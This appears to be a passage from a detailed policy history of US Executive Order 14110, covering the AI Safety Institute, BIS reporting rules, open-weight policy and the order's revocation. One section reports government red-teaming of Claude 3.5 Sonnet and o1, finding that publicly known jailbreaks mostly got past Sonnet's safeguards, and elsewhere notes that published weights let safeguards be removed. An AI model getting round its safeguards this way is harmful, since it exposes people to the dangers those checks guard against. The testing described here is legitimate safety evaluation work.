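Biden had no statute that let him impose the screening framework on suppliers, so he used federal funding. Agencies that fund life-sciences research were to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. Universities buy a lot of DNA with federal grants, which gave suppliers a commercial reason to comply. Buyers using private money could still choose suppliers that did no screening. The funding condition had not taken effect when the order was revoked, because it was due to start three months later, in April 2025.

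### Open model weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can study the model and adapt it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on the risks, the benefits and possible policies. He took no position on whether the government should restrict the publication of weights.

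The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the report on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, then its largest open model. The report recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. It used the same marginal-risk test as the AI Safety Institute, comparing open models with closed ones and with information already on the internet. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It therefore proposed that the government collect evidence about the most capable open models, define warning signs in advance, and keep the ability to act if one appeared.

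The recommendation left developers free to publish what they liked and probably eased fears among start-ups and academics that the order was a first step toward banning open models. But the monitoring it proposed needed staff and money, which the report could not provide.

### The AI Safety Institute

Vice President Harris announced the AI Safety Institute, which the order does not mention, on 1 November 2023, while she was in Britain for the AI Safety Summit. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo set it up within NIST to help carry out her department's new tasks. She used powers the department already had, so revoking the order would not by itself abolish the institute. But no statute established it, so a later secretary could rename, redirect or close it.

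In February 2024 Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the order, as director. She also announced a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations to advise on testing and standards. In April she named Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety. He had helped invent the method of training models on human feedback that was later used to train ChatGPT.

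The institute was small for the work it had to do. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024, about a twentieth of what a single training run at the order's threshold would have cost. Britain had started its own institute with £100 million. The American institute never had more than a few dozen staff, and it depended on AI companies for access to the models it was meant to study.

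The institute obtained that access through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on 29 August 2024. Both companies agreed to let it test major new models before and after public release, and to work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. The institute and its British counterpart would give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The agreements were voluntary and gave the government no right to delay a release. No other developer signed one before the order was revoked.

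The American and British institutes first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. They assessed its capabilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. To assess the capabilities, testers gave the model tasks and compared its results with those of earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in some cases with those of human experts. The comparison with earlier models gives a rough measure of marginal risk, since those models were already publicly available.

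The institutes published their results on 19 November. In biology, Sonnet did worse than human experts on most question types, but it beat them at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences when it had access to specialist software. To test cyberattack skills, the American institute used a public set of 40 hacking exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system or decoding protected data. Sonnet solved 32.5 percent of them, slightly below the best earlier model's 35 percent.

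American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and in most cases the safeguards failed and the model gave answers it should have withheld. The institutes noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models. This result also supports the order's decision to judge a model by what it can do without its safeguards.

The institutes next tested OpenAI's o1. OpenAI released the full version on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. The tests covered the same areas as before, except safeguards. On the 40 hacking exercises, o1 solved 45 percent, ten percentage points more than the best earlier model. It solved every exercise that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography exercises that none of them had. In biology and in software and AI development, its results were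 close to those of the best earlier models.

The institutes had little time to run either test and cautioned that their findings were preliminary. A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that testers had too little time to bring it out. The institutes shared their findings with the companies before release but with the public only afterwards. They had set no level of performance at which a company was supposed to hold a model back. Even so, these were the first times the US government had tested leading models before their release and published the results. Neither test depended on section 4.2 or the Defense Production Act.

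In November 2024 the institute formed a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and other agencies to coordinate tests for national security risks. It also hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar institutes, held in San Francisco.

### Rules for the government's own AI

Biden exempted military and intelligence uses from most of the order's guidance. Instead, he told his staff to draft a national security memorandum on AI within 270 days, and signed it on 24 October 2024. Under the memorandum, AISI became the main point of contact between the government and AI companies for voluntary safety testing, and had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. This was in effect the institute's charter, although a president could cancel it as easily as the order. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic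 Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* records that the NNSA was to lead tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

The memorandum also pressed defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, within the limits of an accompanying framework. Six scholars assessed the order and its products for Brookings (2024), a Washington research institute. One of them, Cameron Kerry, pointed to the framework's bans on tracking people for exercising protected rights and on using AI to suppress free speech. His colleague Mark MacCarthy called the memorandum a missed opportunity because it did not confront lethal autonomous weapons.

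Kerry thought the order's most consequential product was probably OMB's memo M-24-10, which set rules for AI in the rest of the federal government. OMB issued it on 28 March 2024. The memo singled out "rights-impacting" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or helps police identify suspects, and "safety-impacting" AI, such as systems that control robots in a workplace. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to these systems or stop using them. They had to assess each system's likely effects, test it under real-world conditions and monitor it in use. For rights-impacting systems, they also had to look for disparities between demographic groups and reduce them. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a compliance plan.

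This memo had more force than NIST's guides because OMB can instruct agencies. Kerry expected it to affect companies too, since firms that want to sell AI to the government have to help agencies meet the requirements. But agencies could obtain extensions and issue waivers, and they decided which of their systems the memo covered. Sorelle Friedler, another of the Brookings scholars, gave a reason to doubt that they would be thorough. An earlier Trump order already required agencies to list their uses of AI, and the Justice Department listed only four in 2023. None was facial recognition, though government auditors had found that the department used it extensively.

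Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examined what agencies had done by October 2024. Among the largest agencies, 86 percent had published a compliance plan or a statement about their use of AI. By comparison, only 12 percent of the agencies covered by a 2019 Trump order had published their AI plans. Nearly all large agencies had also named a chief AI officer.

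Agencies' follow-through was limited. Of the chief AI officers whose names were public, 89 percent had another main job, such as chief information officer. Of the 42 agencies with compliance plans, 14 mentioned safeguards for their staff's use of generative AI, and nine explained how those safeguards would work. About two thirds of agencies had not asked Congress for AI-specific funding. Excluding the Defense Department, those that had asked requested an average of about $270,000 for the chief AI officer's work. Disclosure improved most clearly. In December 2024 agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, over twice as many as the year before, though some of that increase came from agencies using more AI.

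### Checking the White House's count

On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had "completed on schedule each action" due in its first year, more than a hundred in all.

Many of these actions had little to do with frontier models. The Labor Department published principles for employers that use AI, and other officials confirmed that discrimination law covers automated screening of tenants. The Department of Health and Human Services required health providers to guard against discrimination by software that supports medical decisions. Immigration officials clarified the rules for two visas that AI researchers often use. To widen access to computing power, the National Science Foundation gave more than 150 research teams time on advanced computers. Courtney Radsch argued in the Brookings assessment, however, that the order did little about the market power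 of the largest technology companies. These provisions gave unions, civil rights groups and universities a reason to support the order, but they also gave opponents of Biden's equity and immigration policies a reason to reject all of it.

Stanford researchers did the most detailed outside check, going through the order line by line. They counted a requirement as implemented only if they found public evidence apart from the White House's own announcement. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) reports that the White House said agencies had completed all 21 requirements due within 90 days, but the researchers could confirm 11 as fully implemented. They found eight in progress and no conclusive evidence for the other two. At 180 days, they confirmed 49 of the 69 requirements that the White House claimed as complete, or 71 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S.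 Executive Action on AI*.

Agencies may have met some of the requirements that the researchers could not confirm. They had good reasons to keep some of the work secret, such as their assessments of how AI might make power grids and water systems easier to attack. Other gaps were harder to excuse. The researchers found no evidence, beyond the White House's own statement, that the Transportation Department had set up a working group on AI, a step with little bearing on national security. These results were still much better than those for earlier federal AI policies. In 2022, Stanford HAI could verify less than 40 percent of the requirements in two previous orders and a 2020 statute.

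The White House and Stanford HAI's researchers sometimes disagreed about whether a task was complete. Biden had given the Defense Department a deadline for contracting with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to study AI and biological security, but had set no deadline for finishing the study. The White House counted the task as complete once the department signed the contract, while Stanford marked it as in progress because the academies were still choosing the committee. The academies published the study in March 2025, after the order's revocation. Stanford last updated its assessments on 18 June 2024, so it never checked the White House's claims about the tasks due in July, which included most of the frontier-safety work.

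The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined a much narrower group of tasks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it examined. This is better evidence than a search of public sources because the auditors had access to agency documents and officials. However, they selected management and hiring requirements that had clear deliverables and were due by the end of March 2024. None dealt with frontier models. Some were easy to satisfy, since two required an agency only to "consider" doing something.

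GAO's findings also contradict the claim that every action was on schedule. All 13 requirements were due by the end of March, but the General Services Administration did not issue its final framework for approving new technologies, including generative AI, until 27 June. NIST missed a more important deadline, for establishing red-teaming guidelines, unless publishing a draft counts as establishing them. The order contributed little to some of the listed achievements. For example, the health department had proposed its rule on discrimination in 2022, more than a year before Biden signed the order.

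Agencies therefore completed most of what Biden asked for, and did so unusually quickly, but the White House overstated the result. The number of completed actions is also a poor measure of safety, because most of the tasks were to produce a document, and publishing a guide completes the task whether or not any developer follows it.

There is less evidence that anyone behaved differently. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government early access to their models, and Anthropic built safeguards with the NNSA. The government hired more than 250 AI specialists, and agencies appointed AI officers and disclosed more about their own systems. Companies also sent the Commerce Department their safety test results, under the one part of the order that compelled them to report. Most of the evidence on NIST's guides is about how many people commented on them, and little of it is about how many developers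 changed their practices as a result. Nicol Turner Lee, writing for Brookings, thought the order lacked the enforcement needed to protect civil rights consistently and that Congress would have to supply it.

Nine agencies assessed the risks of AI across all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, finance and water. The Department of Homeland Security used these assessments to write voluntary safety guidelines for owners and operators, which it published in April 2024. It also set up an advisory board whose 22 members included technology executives, academics and public officials. Biden had told his staff to work with agencies to make parts of the guidelines mandatory by 22 December 2024, but no agency had done so when Trump revoked the order four weeks later.

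Even a longer-lived order might have had limited effect here, because independent regulators oversee much of this infrastructure and the order did not bind them. Biden only "encouraged" them to consider making the guidelines mandatory. The Energy Department had to study AI's risks to the power grid, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves the grid's reliability standards, did not have to do anything. In finance, the Treasury Department published the required report on AI and cybersecurity, then went further and brought the financial regulators together for a two-day conference. Aaron Klein, another Brookings scholar, called Treasury's response the gold standard, but added that it remained to be seen what the regulators would do.

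## Compulsory reporting in practice, January 2024 to January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administered the reporting requirements, the only part of Order 14110 that could bind AI developers. BIS is best known for controlling exports, but it also uses section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to survey industries the armed forces depend on. It collected its first reports on frontier AI through one of these surveys and later proposed a permanent reporting rule.

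### The January 2024 survey

BIS sent its questionnaire on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke about the plan the same day at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The survey would give the government information about some of AI companies' most sensitive projects, including their safety testing.

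BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. It did not name the companies or publish the questions. It said only that the survey covered the requirements of section 4.2(a), so the questions presumably dealt with training plans, security, model weights, red-teaming results and large computing clusters.

Under the standing survey rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), anyone who receives a survey must answer it completely by the date in the covering letter. A promise of secrecy to a customer does not excuse a company from answering, and extensions are generally for two weeks at most. If a company does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and then ask a federal court to enforce it. Willful refusal is a crime punishable under section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

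The reporting requirement was the order's only compulsory measure, and BIS treats every answer as confidential, whether or not the company asks. Secrecy probably made companies more candid, but it also means that people outside the government don't know how many companies replied, whether any reported a dangerous test result, or what officials learned from the answers and did with them. Some companies evidently answered, because BIS later described how it would treat those that had already submitted complete information. When the White House announced that agencies had met their 90-day deadlines, Axios observed that the public still knew little about what the agencies were producing.

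The announcement also made the duty sound more permanent than it was. The White House wrote on 29 January 2024 that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share this information". Biden had asked for reports "on an ongoing basis", but the Bureau of Industry and Security had sent one questionnaire to selected companies. The bureau called it a "pilot survey" in a September 2024 press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*.

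BIS's rules punish only people who receive a survey and fail to answer it. A developer therefore probably had no enforceable duty to report if it received no survey, or if it planned a larger model after answering one. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, opened its Memphis cluster later in 2024, and nothing public shows whether it ever had to report the cluster to the government.

### The proposed reporting rule

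On 9 September 2024 BIS released a proposal to make the reports regular. It appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later, and the public had until 11 October to comment. The proposal would have added a new section, 702.7, to the survey rules.

Anyone with a reportable model or cluster would have had to email BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year. Each notice would have covered reportable activities under way and any planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to complete an answer that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to answer a follow-up question unless BIS gave it longer. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying BIS.

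Companies usually plan large training runs well in advance, so the six-month horizon would normally have given officials some warning. But a company that decided on 16 April to start training on 1 May would not have had to notify them until 15 July. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, performs 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so a run of that size could have ended more than six weeks before the notice was due. The company's detailed answers would not have been due until mid-August at the earliest, and it might have released the model by then.

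BIS would have had to ask about training, weights and red-teaming, the order's three subjects for models. It added a fourth, "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks. BIS presented this as a requirement of section 4.2, but the order that the White House sent to Congress has no such item. The questions could also have gone beyond these four subjects, so BIS could have begun asking about accidents or misuse after release, which the order had left out, without writing another rule.

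The proposal kept the order's main threshold for models but changed much of the detail around it.

| | Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in any training run |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
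| Network in a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of a cluster | A single data center | No such condition |
| Who reports on models | Companies | Companies, universities, other organizations and individuals |

Some of these changes settled questions the order had left open. BIS defined training to include post-training stages such as learning from human feedback. It also attached the duty to whoever conducted the run, so a start-up that slightly adjusted someone else's very large model would have had nothing to report, because its own run would be small. BIS did not say whether a developer had to add together the operations from separate stages. If it didn't have to, a company that used 6 × 10^25 operations in each of two stages could have stayed below the threshold.

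The new definition of a cluster raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and BIS gave no reason for the change. This would have made little difference to the newest AI clusters, which typically connected their chips at 400, but it would have excluded many older ones that ran at 200. The new definition also widened the rule by dropping the single-site condition, so a company might have had to count two data centers joined by a fast link as one cluster.

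The words "without sparsity" refer to a feature of some chips that lets them skip multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often advertise a chip's speed with this feature on, which can be double its ordinary speed. BIS told companies to use the speed without the feature, and to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It did not say how precise the numbers in those operations had to be, so a company could not be sure whether a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, like xAI's, was reportable.

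Regular reporting would no longer have covered biological models. BIS said it would cover them in a separate survey, but does not appear to have announced one before Trump revoked the order. The exclusion mattered because models such as ESM3 had already passed 10^23 operations, while no released general model was known to have passed 10^26.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The range is wide given that BIS had surveyed the leading developers eight months earlier, though BIS may have kept it vague to keep their answers confidential. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time.

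The law firm Mayer Brown noted in its summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), that failing to report would have carried the same penalties as ignoring any other BIS survey. The firm also expected the reports to influence later policy, possibly including new licensing controls on AI.

OpenAI's comment to BIS reflected a similar concern, asking the agency to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. Anthropic asked for notices twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of the answers. Under a twice-yearly schedule, a training run that a company planned at short notice could have gone unreported for almost six months.

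Neither company opposed compulsory reporting itself, according to Charlie Bullock's article for the Institute for Law & AI, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024). Bullock supported the rule because, unlike the companies' voluntary commitments, it would let the government choose what to ask and enforce its requests. He also thought BIS needed practice collecting and interpreting safety information before anyone could regulate frontier models more ambitiously.

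Hodan Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, questioned the rule's reliance on compute thresholds. Other opponents argued that the bureau had no legal authority for the rule.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The order's other reporting scheme dealt with foreign developers. American export controls restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent similar chips in a data center outside China. Section 4.2(c) called for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs. Section 4.2(d) called for rules requiring those companies' foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities.

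Trump had started this work on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, when he signed Executive Order 13984. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and quickly moving to others, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not keep track of their customers' identities. The Biden administration asked for comments on the rules in September 2021 and received 21, but had still not proposed any rules when Biden signed Order 14110.

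On 29 January 2024, BIS published a single proposal to carry out both presidents' orders, and it accepted comments until 29 April. Cloud companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers. If a customer was a company, they would also have had to verify the identity of any foreigner who controlled it or owned at least 25 percent of it. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

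Cloud companies would also have had to report any transaction that could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with abilities useful for hacking. Failing to ask what a customer was doing would not have exempted them, because BIS defined knowledge to include awareness that something was highly probable, and treated deliberate ignorance as evidence of that awareness. Foreign resellers would have had to send similar reports to the American company whose computing power they sold, which would have passed them on to the department.

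Few customers would have triggered a report at first. Under the order's interim test, training had to take more than 10^26 operations and run on a cluster that met the reporting threshold. A foreign company could have avoided meeting the test by training for longer on a smaller cluster. The secretary could replace these conditions, and BIS proposed a broad definition that covered models able to help with tasks such as finding software flaws, tricking people into giving up passwords, or spreading disinformation.

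The proposal also included a power to restrict access, which section 705 does not provide. After an investigation, the secretary could have made cloud companies refuse or limit accounts for a particular foreigner, or for customers in a country where many people used American cloud services for hacking. This power came from Trump's order and rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Violators could have faced civil or criminal penalties, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*.

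Some commenters in 2021 had doubted that identity checks would work, because skilled hackers know how to get around them. Others warned about the cost, and said that the power to restrict accounts might drive foreign customers to cloud companies outside the United States. BIS responded by letting companies design their own checks above a minimum standard, and by offering exemptions to those with good security practices. It also excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, which kept the rule within the wording of Trump's order but left an obvious way to avoid the checks.

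The identity checks would have affected far more companies than the 15 or so that BIS expected to report on their own models. They would have applied to almost any business that rented out computing, storage or network services, including many with no role in AI. That breadth may help explain the delay, though BIS never gave a reason for it.

### What became of the two proposals

BIS had not finalized either proposal when Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The comment period had ended 101 days earlier for the reporting rule and almost nine months earlier for the cloud rule. In October 2024, Bullock had expected BIS to adopt an amended reporting rule soon, unless the next administration changed course.

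The reporting rule never took effect. An August 2026 copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) survey regulations, *15 CFR Part 702*, ends at section 702.6 and does not include the section that BIS proposed to add. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal, but a proposed rule does not bind developers either way.

BIS could still have sent AI developers another survey after Trump revoked Order 14110, if the new administration had wanted one. It had cited three sources of authority for the rule: the DPA, Order 14110 and a 2012 order by President Obama that delegated powers under the Act to the Commerce Department. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI but left the other two sources in place.

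The cloud proposal's status since the revocation is less clear. The identity checks still had a basis in Trump's own 2021 order, which he did not revoke that day, but the reports on training runs lost theirs because they had rested on Biden's order. Four years after Trump first asked for the checks, the department had still not put them into force.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed the reports

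Critics disputed the order's use of the DPA within weeks of the signing. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers said it "moves us into a permission based approval process", according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Saif Khan, an adviser at the Commerce Department, replied that officials did not see it as an approval process and needed to understand what the most advanced models could do. Khan was right that developers did not need permission to train or release a model, but that did not settle whether Congress had authorized the government to demand the information.

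An opening statement at a U.S. House hearing put the legal question more directly: "What does this have to do with defense production?" Representative Jay Obernolte pressed Raimondo on the same point in June 2024, saying that Congress had intended the Act for wartime supplies of munitions and that AI developers had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo answered that AI, data centers, satellites and drones were not "tanks and missiles" but the technology of the modern world. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, objected in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) that the reports did nothing to increase production and that there was no shortage of AI to remedy. It also told BIS, in a comment on the proposed rule, that the Act was an emergency statute.

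Ashley Mehra (2025) set out the critics' case in detail in *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Section 705 lets the president demand information for the "enforcement or administration" of the Act. Mehra argued that this wording limits the power to the Act's purpose, securing the goods and services that national defense requires. Congress defined national defense through a list that includes military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents had mostly used the Act for tangible needs, such as minerals in the Cold War and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mehra thought the reports Biden required were better suited to helping officials write future AI regulations.

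Mehra thought that a court might require a clear connection between the reports and the purposes of the Act, as a federal appeals court did when it reviewed an order President Clinton had based on a procurement law. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a general statute. The Supreme Court has used this doctrine mainly against agency regulations.

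Some of Mehra's evidence is weak. Mehra quoted the order's opening sections on purpose and principles to show that Biden was pursuing general social aims, such as labeling AI content and preventing discrimination. But Section 4.2 itself refers to the availability of reliable AI, "including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". The economic stakes also look small for the major questions doctrine. BIS estimated that the work would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $1 million even at $200 an hour, and no company had to delay a release while BIS read its answers.

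BIS had explained the connection with defense in its September proposal. Manufacturers were already using AI in aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software, and dual-use foundation models could improve all of these. The government therefore needed to know who was developing such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could sabotage them. It also had to prepare the defense industry in case hostile states or terrorists used the models to develop weapons.

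Bullock considered the use of the Act novel but lawful. He argued that nothing in section 705 limits the government to one-time surveys, and that the definition of national defense includes many civilian matters. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far from military production, such as supplying natural gas to California during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock acknowledged that BIS had mainly used section 705 for one-time studies of an industry, including one of the AI industry in 1994. Under the proposed rule, reporting would have continued indefinitely, and BIS could have changed its questions and how it used the answers.

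The wording of the statute favors Bullock's side, particularly since Congress expressly added studies of the industrial base in 2003. But some of the questions were more closely connected to defense than others. Information about the security and reliability of models that the armed forces might use fits easily into an industrial survey. Testing whether a chatbot helps terrorists make a biological weapon reveals less about what American industry can supply, so BIS had to rely on the broader argument about preparing for hostile use. A court might have accepted the survey as a whole and still rejected some of the questions. Mehra thought a president could probably require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if he tied the demand to specific foreign threats.

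No court ruled on the dispute. As Bullock pointed out, a lawsuit would probably have had to come from a company that the rule covered, and the leading developers had raised no fundamental objection. None of them sued before Trump revoked the order.

During Trump's second term, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened a much more forceful use of the same Act, telling Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Pentagon would use it against the company unless Anthropic agreed to his terms. Democratic Senators Warren and Kim responded in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the Act to mobilize resources for emergencies and protect national security, not to give Trump and Hegseth a means of extorting American companies.

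## Opposition, failed attempts at legislation, and the revocation

No company sued over the order, so its opponents fought it in Congress and in the 2024 election campaign. In December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed the order, Donald Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would cancel it "on day one" and ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He also claimed there that Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, had used AI to censor political speech.

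The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order. The executive committee of the Republican National Committee approved the text on 8 July, and convention delegates adopted it a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The passage on AI, quoted in Defense One (2024), calls Biden's order "dangerous" and says it held back innovation and forced "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI developers. Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The passage does not specify which parts of the order had the effects it alleges.

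The platform argued that the order slowed American companies down and spread left-wing ideas. Free-market groups and state officials also objected that Biden was making AI policy without Congress. Many opponents held only some of these views, and a few Republicans who disliked the order wanted to make part of the work done under it permanent.

### The burden on innovation

Carl Szabo of the trade group NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order forced officials to create "new, complex burdens on small businesses" and risked giving up America's lead to China. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to regulating "math, FLOPs and R&D" (the order's thresholds are set in FLOPs, or computing operations). He said in December 2023 that his firm would support candidates who shared its views on technology. In summer 2024, his business partner Marc Andreessen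 warned that the United States would "deliberately hamstring" itself while China moved ahead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025).

This exaggerated what the order required of companies. BIS expected its reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies, all well resourced. Small firms were far below the thresholds, except for a few start-ups that trained biological models.

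Critics had a better case when they worried about the regulation that might follow. Huddleston (2024), a technology policy researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, told a House subcommittee that the order's many tasks "lay the groundwork for likely regulation". She contrasted it with Trump's first-term orders on AI, which focused on reducing barriers to innovation. Biden had indeed told his staff to work toward making some safety guidelines for infrastructure mandatory, and BIS's proposed rule would have let officials widen their questions without issuing another rule.

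Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought that large AI companies wanted regulation because it would protect them. In a July 2024 statement, given in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that companies exaggerated dangers that were still theoretical, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauded a new bureaucracy that would keep out their competitors. In September he asked the research organization RAND to explain its role in drafting the order, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). He also complained that a British group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had helped shape AISI's guidance on misuse, and argued that the group should register as a foreign agent.

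Cruz was right that the biggest developers supported much of this work. But the order's reporting duties applied only to the largest models and computing clusters, so leading companies had to file reports that smaller rivals did not. His argument would apply better to a licensing system, which can keep newcomers out of a market, but the order did not create one.

Supporters replied that voters of both parties wanted caution. TIME published a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. The poll is weak evidence of how voters viewed Biden's order, because people can favor caution and still dislike specific rules. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in the White House, pointed to its national security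 safeguards and said Americans should worry if the Trump campaign considered those radical.

### Presidential power and civil rights

In early 2024, twenty Republican attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in response to NIST's request for comments. They argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to let presidents order military supplies, and that the act gave Biden no power to supervise a new technology. Reyes said the country should settle AI policy through its democratic process and "not by executive fiat". His office also wrongly described the order as imposing mandatory testing.

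Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, made the same complaint in March 2024 while chairing a House hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". She said that Congress was deliberately following a "first do no harm approach" and had not authorized the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, according to the U.S. House of Representatives hearing record. The committee was divided over whether Biden had abused his power, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The administration answered that AI threatened national security seriously enough to justify using the Act, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024).

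Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected on political rather than legal grounds. He said in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that the White House should have worked with Congress first, and that by acting alone it had politicized AI and "derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action".

Critics who complained about left-wing ideas objected to different parts of the order. Biden had listed equity and civil rights among its eight principles and told agencies to prevent discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. In a letter quoted by Fox News, the attorneys general feared that officials would go further and use their control over AI for political purposes, "such as censoring responses in the name of combatting 'disinformation'". MeriTalk reported that Cruz objected to NIST's guide to generative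 AI because it treated misinformation, environmental damage and the amplification of social biases as serious risks. Elon Musk and other Trump allies were meanwhile complaining about "woke" chatbots.

The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that Biden's order did not restrict anyone's speech. Its measures on AI-generated content concerned labeling, partly to reduce the harm from impersonation and sexual deepfakes. The four areas in which companies initially had to report test results did not include bias or disinformation. The attorneys general were therefore describing a possible future abuse of the reporting power. On discrimination, however, the two sides disagreed about what the government should do. Fields-Meyer summarized Trump's message to people whom an AI system had treated unfairly as "You're on your own", while Republicans considered much of the work against discrimination an attempt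 to build a political agenda into the technology.

### The bills of 2024

Jay Obernolte, the most determined Republican critic of the DPA reports in the House, was also trying to give AISI a permanent legal basis. He had challenged Raimondo over the DPA in June 2024, and on 9 September he introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act with Ted Lieu, a Democrat and fellow Californian. Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, joined them as sponsors (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 9497*, 2024). The committee approved the bill on 11 September.

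Obernolte's bill would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability within NIST to research and evaluate the safety and resilience of AI systems (DLA Piper, 2024). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) put the authorized funding at $10 million, the same amount Congress had made available to AISI for fiscal year 2024.

The Senate had moved first, in May 2024, when Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues published a plan to pass a series of separate AI bills and raise federal spending on non-defense AI work to $32 billion a year. The Senate Commerce Committee pulled several of the bills from its agenda that month but approved them on 31 July (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The main one was the Future of AI Innovation Act, from the committee's Democratic chair, Maria Cantwell, and the Indiana Republican Todd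 Young. Transformer reported that it would have formally established AISI, directed it to develop standards and voluntary guidelines, and set up new facilities for testing models with the national laboratories.

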